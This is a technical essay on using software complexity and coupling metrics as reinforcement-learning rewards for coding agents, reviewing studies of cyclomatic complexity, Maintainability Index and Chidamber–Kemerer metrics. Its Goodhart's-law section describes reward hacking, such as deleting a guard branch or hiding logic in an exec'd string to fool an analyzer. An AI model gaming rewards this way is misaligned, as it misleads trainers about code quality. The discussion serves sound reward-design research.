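# Classic Software Complexity Metrics as Training Targets for Coding Agents

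## What a code metric must do to serve as a training target

Software complexity metrics are numbers that a program computes from source code without running it. The best known measure the branches in a function, the links between classes or the depth of an inheritance hierarchy. For decades developers and researchers have read high values as a warning of defects and costly maintenance. Language models now write a large share of new code, and the companies that train them need automatic ways to score it. They could use these metrics to reward models for code with few branches and loose coupling, in the expectation that it would be more maintainable. But even if a metric describes existing human-written code well, using it as a reward may not have that effect.

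### How tests train a coding agent

A coding agent is a language model that reads, edits and runs code over many steps to finish a software task, such as fixing a reported fault in an existing repository. Developers first train the model on large amounts of text and code, then improve it by reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a scoring program gives each attempt a numerical reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward behavior more likely. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes this loop for a commercial agent, with the model attempting each sampled problem several times before the training procedure updates its weights.

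The usual reward comes from tests, small programs that run the code and check the result. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and should pass once the agent has done what the task asks. Pass-to-pass tests already pass, and guard existing behavior. Under what Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, describe as the standard recipe, the reward for a task with m tests is

R = o₁ × o₂ × … × oₘ

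where each o is 1 if that test passes and 0 if it fails. One failure makes the whole product zero.

Xu and colleagues then compare the attempts within a group, by default subtracting the average reward of the other attempts from each attempt's reward. If two of eight attempts pass, each passing attempt gets 1 − 1/7 = 6/7 and each failing one gets 0 − 2/7 = −2/7. Training makes the steps in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing attempts less likely. If all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. The same happens if all eight pass, even if some patches are much clearer than others.

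Xu and colleagues tried to address the all-fail case by rewarding the fraction of tests passed. This finer-grained reward worked worse than the cruder one, and the model's performance collapsed early in training. They attribute the collapse to test suites made up mostly of pass-to-pass tests. A patch can earn most of the reward by breaking nothing, so an agent that attempts the requested change risks losing more reward than it could gain.

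Tests are a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the quality one wants. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) judges such proxies by whether they can be run at training scale, how much of the user's intent they reflect, and whether they remain reliable as the model gets better at exploiting them. It concludes that unit tests scale well and resist exploitation fairly well but reflect little of the user's intent.

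### What tests leave out

Tests mostly don't measure maintainability, the ease with which someone can later change the code, because they check what the code does today. Two patches with identical behavior get identical rewards, even if one will take a week to extend.

For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main*, by the evaluation organization METR (2026), four active maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing their origin. METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after adjusting for noise in the reviews (the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches that the projects had merged). Some rejections were for code that didn't work rather than for poor code quality, so the figure overstates the maintainability problem. The agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025 and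 had no chance to respond to feedback.

Measuring maintainability directly requires a second task that builds on the code. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed the bodies of functions in real repositories, had agents rewrite them, and kept the rewrites that passed the existing tests. An agent then attempted the same follow-on issue separately on the agent's version and the human original. Agents did worse on agent-written code in twelve of sixteen pairings of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 percentage points. Differences in cyclomatic complexity did not explain which follow-on tasks failed. The odds ratio was 0.92, where 1 means no relation, though the 95% interval of 0.53 to 1.61 is wide enough to include a moderate effect in either direction. Changes in how the code validated input and handled errors did help explain the failures,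 with an odds ratio of 1.83.

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more reassuring result. Over 1,996 paired comparisons, agents' solve rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own earlier changes than when they built on the developers' changes. The loss came mainly from cases where the inherited code already failed earlier tests. Where the inherited code passed all of those tests and the next task was still unsolved, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code, a difference within the noise. If this holds generally, stricter testing would bring most of the benefit that a maintainability reward could. I would be cautious about applying this to large systems, since the median repository had only 1,744 lines of Python and bad structure can do little harm at that size. In both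 studies, agents also did the later maintenance, so the effect on human maintainers is still unknown.

### The metrics and their appeal

Four metrics recur in the literature. Three apply to classes, the units of object-oriented code that bundle data with functions (methods) and can inherit from one another.

- Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a function, normally its decision points, such as each `if` or `while`, plus one.
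- Coupling between objects (CBO) is the number of other classes to which a class is coupled.
- Response for a class (RFC) is the number of methods that can run when an object of the class receives a message.
- Depth of inheritance tree (DIT) is the longest path from a class up to the root of its hierarchy.

A static analyzer, a program that inspects source code without running it, can calculate all of these with little compute, returns the same answer every time and needs no human labels. By contrast, Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark that grades whether a maintainer would merge a change, and more than twenty open-source developers spent over 40 hours on each of its tasks. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than fifty papers, adds that scores from deterministic tools do not depend on any model, while learned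 judges can drift as models change. It recommends grounding finer-grained rewards in signals such as tests and static analyzers.

Metrics can also break ties between patches that pass the tests. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) addresses which of the eight passing patches deserves stronger reinforcement, using a second agent that inspects the code, runs checks and ranks the candidates. A branch count would also produce a ranking, with almost no compute. Ties get more common as agents improve, and Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, puts the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 repository tasks, at 97% as of September 2026.

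Some training methods divide each attempt's advantage by the spread of rewards in its group, which can cause problems when a metric is used to break ties. If every attempt passes, the spread comes entirely from the tie-breaking term, so a difference of one branch can produce as strong a training signal as a much larger difference would. The Cursor team, which uses auxiliary rewards for coding style, omitted this division because it greatly magnified small differences in behavior among equally correct attempts.

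### Prediction and control

A thermometer predicts illness well. Holding it under the cold tap lowers the reading and cures nobody.

The same distinction applies to code metrics. A metric has predictive validity to the degree that it forecasts an outcome such as defects or maintenance effort. A trainer needs a different property, which has no settled name and which we will call target validity, the degree to which optimizing the metric's score also improves the quality wanted. Neither property guarantees the other. Among surgeons who all scrub thoroughly, scrubbing time may not predict infections, yet a hospital that stopped rewarding scrubbing would soon see more infections. Similarly, a metric could show no link to defects in code by careful developers and still matter once a model writes code that no careful developer would.

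Masud and colleagues ask researchers to report the rank correlation between a proxy reward and a more trustworthy measure. This tests predictive validity, and a metric can pass the test before training and fail it afterwards. They also advise watching for the point during training where reward and accuracy diverge, which comes much closer to testing the metric as a target.

Four questions help to separate a good predictor from a usable target.

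1. Does the metric carry information beyond code size? Long functions have more branches and more places for bugs, so a branch count can track bugs merely because both grow with length. This is size confounding. Researchers check for it by holding size fixed, for instance with partial correlation, and if nothing remains, the trainer might as well count lines.
2. Does changing the metric cause the outcome to change? Correlations in existing code cannot settle this; somebody has to alter the code and see what happens. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) did so with six matched pairs of cleaner and messier code and 33 tasks. Cleaner code made no difference to whether agents finished, but they left a smaller footprint in doing the work. That is causal evidence for cleanliness as a whole, and it does not isolate any single metric.
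3. Can someone improve the metric without improving the code? Often the definition alone gives the answer, because one cheap trick is enough to prove the point. How often a model will find the trick takes an experiment.
4. Does the relation survive strong optimization? A small nudge toward fewer branches may help where thousands of training updates in the same direction do damage.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

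Charles Goodhart described the worry behind the fourth question in a 1975 paper on British monetary management, writing that any regularity seen in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind such collapses. It uses G for the goal, which the person in charge cannot observe directly, and M for the metric that stands in for it. Here, G is ease of maintenance, and M is a score that rises as cyclomatic complexity falls.

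Regressional Goodhart needs nothing more than an imperfect metric. If M = G + noise, then picking the highest M picks lucky noise along with real quality. With independent, normally distributed G and noise of equal spread, a patch four points above average on M will on average be only two points above average on G. In code, the noise might look like this:

`total = price - 5 * (qty > 10)`

The line handles two cases, as an `if` would, but contains no decision point for a standard tool to count. A programmer might write it without trying to lower the score. A trainer who keeps the patch with the lowest M out of eight will tend to keep this one and overestimate the gain, although choosing by M is still better than choosing at random.

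In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes the code into a region where the old relation no longer holds. Splitting a function of forty branches into several smaller ones may well help a reader. Drive every function toward the minimum score of 1, and the program dissolves into hundreds of fragments:

`def step_17(x): return step_18(x + 1)`

No study of ordinary human code includes enough such programs to show how the metric behaves on them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and describes extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate.

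Causal Goodhart arises when someone acts on the metric and the action bypasses whatever tied it to the goal. Hard problems cause both extra branches and extra bugs, and deleting a branch leaves the problem as hard as before. Suppose an agent replaces `return total / count if count else 0` with

`return total / count`

Suppose a coding agent deletes a function's only branch, a check for an empty list. Complexity falls from 2 to 1, and the function now crashes on an empty list. If no test covers that case, the reward goes up. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes a similar failure in chatbots. If informative answers happen to be long, a reward that favors length produces longer answers that are no better. Choosing among patches written without regard to the metric cannot cause this failure, but reinforcement learning can, because the model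 learns to write patches that score well on the metric.

The last variant, adversarial Goodhart, involves a second party whose goals differ from those of whoever set the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is the bounty on dead cobras that British authorities supposedly offered in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. In training, the trainer posts the bounty and the model collects it:

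`exec(RULES)`

Here `RULES` is a text string that holds forty branches of program logic. Python runs all of them, but an analyzer that does not look inside strings finds a single statement. This is reward hacking, or gaming, which means raising the reward in ways that do not serve its purpose. A training process that reinforces whatever scores well can produce it without any malice in the model. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton thought their models were too weak to use adversarial strategies. Four years later, the Qwen Team described reward hacking as an inevitable result of sustained optimization toward an imperfect objective.

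The severity of the problem depends on the size of the rare, large errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes the same model, M = G + error, and finds only a very weak effect when the errors follow a normal distribution. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the correlation between M and G turns negative among the top values of M, so better scores go with worse outcomes. Cyclomatic complexity may have such thick-tailed errors, because a string passed to `exec` can hold any amount of logic at a measured complexity of 1, which leaves the error with no upper limit.

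## Cyclomatic complexity and its relation to code length

Cyclomatic complexity began as a replacement for counting lines. In the 1970s some companies kept programs manageable by limiting their length, to 50 lines at IBM and two pages at TRW. McCabe (1976), in *A Complexity Measure*, objected that 50 lines can hold 25 `IF` statements in a row, which allows 2²⁵, or about 33.5 million, routes through the code. Testers would only ever try a tiny fraction of them. He proposed limiting cyclomatic complexity, which measures branching, instead. People have argued ever since about whether it measures anything that a line count doesn't.

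### Counting independent paths

McCabe wanted to count the paths through a program, but a loop can repeat any number of times, so a program with a loop may have infinitely many. He therefore counted only independent paths, the smallest set from which one can build every other path by addition and subtraction.

The calculation starts from a control-flow graph. Each node is a block of code that runs from top to bottom without branching, and each edge is a possible step from one block to another. Then

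V(G) = E − N + 2P

for E edges, N nodes and P separate graphs. A single function has one graph, so its P is 1. Here is a short function, adapted from Watson and McCabe (1996), in *Structured Testing*, a guide for the US standards institute NIST:

```
def adjust(a, x, y):
    if x:            # block A
        a = a + 1    # block B
    if y:            # block C
        a = a - 1    # block D
    return a         # block E
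```

It has five nodes and six edges: A→B, A→C, B→C, C→D, C→E and D→E. So V(G) = 6 − 5 + 2 = 3.

The function has four possible paths, since each of its two conditions can be true or false, but only three are independent. The edges of the path that visits both B and D equal those of the path that visits B but not D, plus those of the path that visits D but not B, minus those of the path that visits neither.

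In practice, counting decisions gives V(G) without drawing the graph. In code without branches, every block except the last has exactly one outgoing edge, so E = N − 1 and V(G) = 1. Each two-way decision adds one outgoing edge, so with D decisions, E = N − 1 + D and V(G) = D + 1. McCabe counted `if x and y` as two decisions, because it works like one `if` inside another, and a case statement with k branches as k − 1. Measurement tools don't all follow these rules, so they can give the same function different scores.

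### Testing and the limit of 10

McCabe's purpose was testing. Suppose `adjust` should always return `a` unchanged, so the code above is wrong. One test with both conditions true and another with both false will run every line and take every branch in both directions. Both tests pass, because the two errors cancel in the first and never occur in the second. Any three independent paths must include one where only one condition holds, and the test of that path fails. McCabe's method requires V(G) tests, although he was clear that passing them does not prove a program correct.

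McCabe suggested an upper limit of 10 for each module's cyclomatic complexity, which he called "reasonable, but not magical". Programmers who exceeded it had to split off subfunctions or redo the work. He made an exception for large case statements, where many simple alternatives follow one choice. Watson and McCabe later reported that some organizations had successfully used limits as high as 15, and advised teams to either stay within the limit or explain in writing why they had exceeded it.

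McCabe's own evidence linking complexity to reliability was weak. A project team gave him 24 Fortran subroutines from a real-time graphics system, ten of which had complexities between 16 and 64. He reported a close correlation between the subroutines' ranking by complexity and the team's ranking of them by reliability, but gave no coefficient. The team had picked those subroutines because they were troublesome, so he had no trouble-free code to compare them with.

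McCabe proposed an upper limit on V(G). He considered code with a V(G) of 3 to 7 well structured and did not suggest reducing it to 1. A reward that keeps rising as V(G) falls goes well beyond his recommendation.

### Halstead volume, the Maintainability Index and cognitive complexity

Other metrics try to capture what a branch count leaves out. Halstead volume, from Maurice Halstead's 1977 book *Elements of Software Science*, treats code as a string of symbols:

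volume = n × log₂ k

Halstead volume is n × log₂ k, where n is the total number of operators and operands and k is the number of different ones. The statement `a = a + 1` has five symbols, four of them different, so its volume is 5 × log₂ 4 = 10. Code that uses many different names scores higher than code of the same length that repeats a few, but volume depends mostly on n, which is the code's length in symbols. Shape of Code's *Halstead/McCabe* (2025), a blog analysis of 730,000 Java methods, found that volume grows roughly as the number of lines to the power of 1.2.

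The Maintainability Index combines Halstead volume, cyclomatic complexity and lines. As Van Deursen (2014), in *Think Twice Before Using the "Maintainability Index"*, recounts, Paul Oman and Jack Hagemeister collected engineers' ratings of a small number of Hewlett-Packard systems in the early 1990s and used regression to find the mix of metrics that best matched them. Without an optional term for comments, the formula is

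MI = 171 − 5.2 ln(volume) − 0.23 V(G) − 16.2 ln(lines)

and higher values are supposed to mean more maintainable code. Microsoft's *Maintainability Index Range and Meaning* (2007) describes the version in its Visual Studio programming tool, which multiplies the result by 100/171 and replaces negative values with zero. Scores of 20 and above are green, and scores below 10 are red.

The coefficients of the Maintainability Index give branches little weight. Doubling the lines of code lowers the index by 16.2 × ln 2, or about 11.2 points before rescaling, and the increase in volume that normally comes with it lowers the index by about 4 more. It would take 49 additional decision points to match the 11.2 points from lines alone. Shape of Code replaced volume and complexity with estimates from line counts and got within 10% of the true index for 99.7% of the methods. That margin is fairly wide,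 because at a typical score of 100 it allows an error of ten points, the same change as making a method 50% longer. Even so, a model rewarded for a higher Maintainability Index would mostly learn to write shorter functions. Van Deursen advises developers to look at lines of code instead of the index.

Cognitive complexity is less closely tied to code length than V(G) is. Campbell, in *Cognitive Complexity, Because Testability != Understandability*, introduced it for the code analyzers sold by her employer, SonarSource, arguing that V(G) measures how hard code is to test but not how hard it is to follow. Each break in the top-to-bottom flow raises the score, and a break nested inside another raises it by more. An `if` that contains a `for` that contains a `while` scores 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, but the same three statements in sequence score 3. V(G) is 4 in both cases. A `switch` statement adds only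 1, however many simple cases it has. Campbell also designed the metric to be a target. She expected developers to try to improve whatever the tool measured, and chose the rules to encourage good habits.

Lavazza (2022), in *An Extended Study of the Correlation of Cognitive Complexity-related Code Measures*, compared cognitive complexity with older metrics on 3,610 Java methods, leaving out the very simple and the very complex. Its rank correlation was 0.85 with cyclomatic complexity and 0.72 with lines of code. A model that combined cyclomatic complexity, nesting depth and lines of code had an R² of 0.95, meaning that it accounted for 95% of the variation in cognitive complexity. Lavazza concludes that cognitive complexity adds no knowledge beyond the older measures taken together. That seems fair, but those measures include nesting depth, which cyclomatic complexity ignores and which Campbell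 designed cognitive complexity to penalize. Experiments with readers would be needed to test whether the higher score for nested code matches what they find difficult.

### Is cyclomatic complexity just a line count?

By definition, V(G) does not depend on length. Inserting a hundred assignments into a function leaves its V(G) unchanged. Watson and McCabe show a 282-line function with a complexity of 1 and a 30-line function with a complexity of 28. But they picked those functions to make the point, and complexity and length could still rise together in most code.

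Shepperd, in *A critique of cyclomatic complexity as a software metric* (1988), reviewed the early studies and concluded that for a large class of software, cyclomatic complexity, or V(G), is "no more than a proxy for" lines of code. In over a third of the studies, lines of code predicted the outcome of interest, such as errors or development time, better than V(G) did. He warned that correlation coefficients come out too high when a few very large values dominate the data. He also discussed an earlier suggestion that the relation depends on the kind of program. The number of branches should correlate closely with the number of lines in an operating system full of decisions, but may hardly do so in code with long stretches of calculation.

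Graylin Jay and colleagues made the strongest version of the redundancy claim in *Cyclomatic Complexity and Lines of Code* (2009). They reported a stable, practically perfect linear relation between V(G) and lines of code across languages and programmers, and concluded that V(G) had no explanatory power of its own. Using files from some 2,200 open-source projects and taking logarithms of both counts, they got R² values between 0.73 and 0.83, or between 0.87 and 0.97 with a regression method based on medians. That method reduces the influence of random measurement error, but line and branch counts have no such error, so it also smooths away real differences between files, which are what the dispute is about.

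*Empirical analysis of the relationship between CC and SLOC* (Landman, Vinju and Serebrenik, 2014) measured 17.8 million Java methods individually, the level at which McCabe had defined the metric. It found only a moderate linear correlation between cyclomatic complexity and lines of code. An extended study with the same main title (Landman, Serebrenik and colleagues, 2016) covered 17.6 million Java methods after stricter filtering and added 6.3 million C functions. The table gives the extended study's R² values between the two, with the later correction to the C figure for single functions.

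| Unit of measurement | Java | Java, after logs | C | C, after logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single method or function | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Whole file | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.84 |
| File, counting function bodies only | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

An R² of 0.40 corresponds to a correlation coefficient of about 0.63 and means that a linear fit on line count leaves 60% of the variation in complexity unexplained. When Landman and colleagues stopped counting "and" and "or" as decisions, the R² for Java rose only from 0.40 to 0.41, so the counting rule was not the reason for the low figure.

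A few enormous functions had a much larger effect. Half of the Java methods have three lines or fewer, while the longest has 33,850. Dropping the longest 0.1% of functions raises R² to 0.59 for Java and 0.67 for C. Landman and colleagues argue against treating those functions as outliers. They read small random samples of the largest ones and found that about half were ordinary code rather than generated code. That is a good reason to keep them in the study, but a coding agent will rarely write a thousand-line function, so the higher R² values are probably the better guide for the functions it does write.

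### What the logarithm changes

Taking logarithms also reduces the influence of the largest functions and allows for a curved relation. If complexity grows as a power of length, a plot of the two logarithms is a straight line. After this transformation, R² rises to around 0.7 for single functions in both languages.

Landman and colleagues do not accept this as evidence of redundancy, because a small error on the logarithmic scale can be a large error in the number of branches. An error of 0.3 in the base-10 logarithm is a factor of two, the difference between 10 branches and 20. Shape of Code disagrees, calling Halstead's and McCabe's metrics a complicated way of counting lines and criticizing researchers for expecting a straight-line relation. The criticism about expecting a straight line is right in principle, because V(G) would be redundant if any curve predicted it exactly from length.

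The curve predicts a method's complexity only roughly, however. Shape of Code's fit is 0.45 × lines^0.71, which gives about 12 for a Java method of 100 lines. Landman and colleagues found that, rare exceptions aside, methods of that length range from 1 to 40. The blog's main test used the Maintainability Index and shows that the index is mostly length. It provides little evidence about V(G), because complexity contributes so little to the index that replacing it with almost anything would leave the result about the same.

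Rank correlation measures whether longer functions tend to be more complex, without assuming that the relationship is linear. It's also closer to what a trainer would use when ranking several patches. Over all functions it is high, at 0.80 for Java and 0.83 for C, but much of that comes from the many tiny functions with no branches. Among the tenth of Java methods with 20 lines or more, it falls to 0.50, and among the longest 1% to 0.33. Correlations usually weaken when a sample covers less of the range, so that may explain some of the drop. But the drop is also consistent with the wide spread in V(G) at 100 lines. V(G) adds almost nothing to a line count for very short functions, but the two can differ more as functions get longer.

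In 2017 Landman, Serebrenik and colleagues published a *Corrigendum* to the larger study. It corrects the R² for C functions from 0.44 to 0.43. More seriously, it reports a bug in the code that fitted the curves after the logarithmic transformation, which made the fitted lines in several plots wrong. One line missed the file-level data almost entirely. The original paper attributed this to skew in the data, but the corrigendum attributes it to the bug. The published equations for those curves are therefore unsafe to reuse, but the conclusions about redundancy stand because they rest on the correlations and the spread of the data.

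### How adding up functions creates a correlation

Single functions show only a moderate relation between complexity and length. Landman and colleagues attribute the strong relation found in so many earlier studies to aggregation. Many researchers had added up the complexity of all the functions in a file and compared the total with the length of the file.

A made-up example shows why this matters. Suppose a language allows only four kinds of function:

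| Function | Lines | V(G) |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 2 |
| b | 10 | 6 |
| c | 20 | 2 |
| d | 20 | 6 |

With equal numbers of each kind, the correlation between lines and complexity is exactly zero, so knowing that a function has 20 lines doesn't help in guessing its complexity. These functions can then be grouped into three files, with one of each kind in the first, two of each in the second, and five of each in the third.

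| File | Functions | Total lines | Total V(G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 60 | 16 |
| 2 | 8 | 120 | 32 |
| 3 | 20 | 300 | 80 |

The totals lie on a straight line, so R² has gone from 0 to 1 even though no function has changed. The correlation exists only because both totals grow with the number of functions in the file.

The files don't need to be so neat. Suppose each file draws its functions at random from the four kinds and is equally likely to hold 2, 10 or 30 of them. The average function has 15 lines and a complexity of 4, so the covariance between a file's total lines and total complexity is 15 × 4 × the variance of the number of functions. R² across files is about 0.96, and it gets closer to 1 as the number of functions varies more between files.

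The "plus one" in the definition makes this worse. Because of McCabe's P term, the complexity of a collection of functions is the sum of their separate complexities, so a file's total is its number of decisions plus its number of functions. A class with fifty methods and no decisions scores 50. Splitting one function into several also raises the total, even though each piece scores lower.

The effect is clear in real Java code, where R² rises from 0.40 for methods to 0.64 for files. In C, it falls slightly, from 0.43 for functions to 0.39 for files. C files contain widely varying amounts of code outside any function, such as type definitions, which adds lines but no branches. When Landman and colleagues counted only the lines inside functions, R² for C files rose to 0.70.

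An even starker case is a 1984 study by Victor Basili and Barry Perricone, which found no correlation between length and complexity across the modules of a Fortran system. They then sorted the modules into five groups by size, averaged the complexity in each group, and got an R² of 0.94 from the five averages. Averaging removed the scatter that had hidden any trend. This mechanism differs from adding up whole files, but the result is just as uninformative about individual modules.

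Aggregation can't explain all the high correlations in the older literature, because some studies measured single subroutines and still reported high values, including an R² of 0.96 for 7,000 Pascal procedures in a commercial system. Landman and colleagues suggest that those results, which came from other languages and smaller collections of code, don't carry over to modern Java and C. They could not check this because the original data no longer exist, and they describe their explanation of the file-level results as a conjecture too.

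A reward that penalizes the total complexity of a patch or file will mostly penalize code size. Penalizing only the most complex function creates a different incentive, because the number of branches in a single function is less closely tied to its number of lines.

### What non-redundancy proves

The claim that cyclomatic complexity, V(G), is redundant with line count fails for single functions of any real length. Two 100-line methods can have complexities of 2 and 35. A coding agent rewarded for low V(G) can therefore increase its reward without shortening the code.

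An only moderate correlation with length doesn't make cyclomatic complexity useful. Adding a random number to every function's line count would also produce a metric that correlates only moderately with length, though the random number adds no information about the code. The part of cyclomatic complexity that length doesn't explain could reflect difficult logic, or it could reflect harmless habits, such as writing a long list of simple cases as a `switch` instead of a lookup table.

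A strong correlation would not have proved the metric useless either. If length explained 90% of the variation in complexity, the remaining 10% might still be related to bugs. Landman and colleagues had no records of defects or maintenance work, so they couldn't test this. Testing it would require comparing functions of the same length to see whether those with more branches have more defects or take more work to change.

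## What coupling and inheritance depth count, and what experiments on them found

Cyclomatic complexity measures one function at a time. A program made entirely of short, simple functions can still be hard to change, because a developer has to follow calls through many of them to find out what happens. Coupling and inheritance metrics are meant to capture that difficulty by counting the links between classes.

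### Five metrics on a small hierarchy

Object-oriented programmers describe calling an object's method as sending the object a message. A class that inherits from another, its superclass, has all of the superclass's data and methods. It can add its own methods or override inherited ones with new versions. Two classes are coupled if the methods of one use the methods or data of the other. A change to one may then break the other.

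These five Python classes could belong to a small bank:

```
class Log:
    def write(self, text):
        print(text)

class Account:
    log = Log()
    balance = 0
    def deposit(self, x):
        self.balance += x
        self.log.write("in")
    def withdraw(self, x):
        self.balance -= x
        self.log.write("out")

class Savings(Account):
    def add_interest(self, rate):
        self.deposit(self.balance * rate)

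class Checking(Account):
    def withdraw(self, x):
        if x <= self.balance + 100:
            super().withdraw(x)

class StudentChecking(Checking):
    def withdraw(self, x):
        if x <= 50:
            super().withdraw(x)
```

The best-known metrics for such code come from Chidamber and Kemerer (1994), in *A metrics suite for object oriented design*. Their suite has six metrics. One of them, lack of cohesion in methods (LCOM), concerns whether the methods of a class use the same data. Three others are the metrics of inheritance depth (DIT), coupling (CBO) and response (RFC) introduced earlier. CBO counts links in either direction, and RFC is the size of the set M ∪ R, where M contains the class's own methods and R contains the methods that they call. The remaining two are:

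- Weighted methods per class (WMC) is the sum of the complexities of a class's methods. The definition leaves the measure of complexity open, and if every method counts as 1, WMC is simply the number of methods.
- Number of children (NOC) is the number of classes that inherit directly from the class.

With every method weighted as 1, and ignoring Python's built-in functions and classes, the bank's values are:

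| Class | WMC | DIT | NOC | CBO | RFC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `Log` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| `Account` | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| `Savings` | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| `Checking` | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| `StudentChecking` | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

`Account` has a CBO of 3 because it uses `Log` and two subclasses use it. Its RFC is also 3, counting its own two methods and `Log.write`. The first version of the suite, *Towards a Metrics Suite for Object Oriented Design* (1991), left inheritance out of CBO. Under that rule, `Account` would score 1 and the three classes below it would score 0.

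The RFC formula follows calls only one step. When a student withdraws money, three `withdraw` methods run one after another, then `Log.write`. To understand the withdrawal, someone has to read four methods in four classes, but the RFC of `StudentChecking` is 2.

Chidamber and Kemerer left open whether a high DIT is good or bad. In the 1991 version, they wrote that a deeper class is likely to inherit more methods, which makes it more complex, but also that depth is generally better than breadth because it promotes method reuse.

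### Testing what the metrics measure

A metric has construct validity to the degree that it measures the property it is named after. Arif, Kuutila and Ralph (2026), in *Assessing the Construct Validity of Object-Oriented, Class-Level Code Quality Metrics*, tested this for a large set of class metrics. Nobody can observe coupling directly, but if it is a real property of classes, different counts of it should correlate more strongly with each other across classes than with counts of size.

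Exploratory factor analysis uses a table of correlations to find groups of metrics that behave this way. It represents each group by a hidden variable, called a factor, and gives each metric a loading that measures how closely the metric follows the factor. A loading of 0.7 means that the factor accounts for about half of the metric's variance, since 0.7² = 0.49.

Arif and colleagues started with 96 class-level metrics from three tools, Designite, JHawk and Understand. They dropped 33 that did not suit factor analysis and nine that correlated too closely with others for it to work. That left 54, which they computed for 1,279 classes of Apache Maven, a build tool for Java. They then removed ten metrics that the factors explained poorly and ten that loaded on the wrong factor, such as a cohesion metric that followed size. The final 34 metrics formed six factors, which explained 85% of the variance.

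Confirmatory factor analysis takes such a grouping as given and checks it on new data. Arif and colleagues used 22 other open-source Java projects, with between 506 and 19,833 classes each. Ten of the 34 metrics now had low loadings, and 24 held up. The six constructs were:

- size
- cohesion, how well the parts of a class belong together
- in-coupling, how much other classes use the class
- out-coupling, how much the class uses others
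- sub-inheritance, which concerns the classes below it
- sup-inheritance, which concerns the classes above it.

Many of the 24 metrics overlap. Eleven count size in some form, such as lines or statements, and the two remaining cohesion metrics are variants of one formula. Removing the metrics that loaded on an unexpected factor also made the rest appear to group more cleanly. The result is good evidence that these constructs are distinct, but the study did not test whether any of them affects defects or maintenance.

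### Why coupling and inheritance each split in two

In-coupling and out-coupling had a correlation of only 0.23 across the 22 projects. In a large program, for example, hundreds of classes may write to a `Log` class that uses none of them, while the class that starts the program may use dozens of others and be used by none. For inheritance, the correlation between a class's ancestors and its descendants was only 0.02. A class at the top of a hierarchy can have many descendants and no ancestors, and the reverse can be true at the bottom.

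CBO therefore adds together a class's outgoing and incoming links, which have little to do with each other. San Diego State University's *Doc 6, Metrics* (1997), a set of lecture notes, treats many outgoing links as undesirable but many incoming links as a sign of good design and reuse. Every outgoing link from one class is an incoming link to another, so a program as a whole cannot have many of one and few of the other. If ten more classes in the bank program started using `Log` instead of each containing its own logging code, the CBO of `Log` would rise from 1 to 11. A penalty on the highest CBO in the program would discourage that change.

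Several other metrics in the Chidamber–Kemerer suite did badly. JHawk's version of LCOM followed size instead of cohesion. The six factors explained too little of Understand's RFC for it to stay in the analysis. NOC, which should be a simple measure of sub-inheritance, had loadings of only 0.24 and 0.42 in two tools. The number of methods, which is WMC with equal weights, had a loading of only 0.36 on size. DIT did well, at least in Understand, where its loading on sup-inheritance was 0.89. It seems to measure how much ancestry a class has, but this result doesn't show whether more ancestry is harmful.

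Arif and colleagues left complexity out from the start, so it is not among the six constructs. Cyclomatic complexity is measured for each method, and tools produce a class value by summing or averaging. An average can hide one very complex method among many simple ones, and a sum grows with the number of methods, which is the aggregation problem Landman and colleagues found in files. Arif and colleagues suggest instead a multilevel model that treats methods as separate units within their classes.

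### One name, several counts

Some of these failures may come from the tools rather than the original definitions. According to SciTools' *Chidamber & Kemerer*, the documentation for Understand, the tool's "RFC" counts a class's own methods but not the methods they call in other classes. It would give `Account` a 2 instead of a 3. Those calls distinguish RFC from a count of methods, so the poor result for Understand's version is weak evidence about the metric that Chidamber and Kemerer defined.

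Understand also offers two versions of WMC. One gives every method a weight of 1 and the other adds up the methods' cyclomatic complexity, so `Checking` scores either 1 or 2. *Metric Descriptions* for ckjm, another measurement tool, defines CBO by outgoing links alone, including inheritance. That would lower `Account`'s CBO from 3 to 1. ckjm also starts DIT at 1 instead of 0, because every Java class inherits from the built-in class `Object`.

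A different starting point does not affect comparisons between classes, as long as everyone uses the same tool. But Arif and colleagues found that Designite's DIT had a correlation of only 0.27 with JHawk's and 0.33 with Understand's. Different starting points cannot explain this, because adding 1 to every value leaves a correlation unchanged. Arif and colleagues did not look for the cause, but some tools may trace inheritance only within the project's own code, while others continue into the libraries it uses.

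The study's two versions of CBO ended up in different groups. JHawk's CBO had a loading of 0.85 on in-coupling for Maven, and Understand's had a loading of 0.78 on out-coupling. A reward based on CBO therefore has to specify the tool, because penalizing JHawk's version would mostly discourage an agent from writing classes that other classes use, while penalizing Understand's would mostly discourage it from using other classes.

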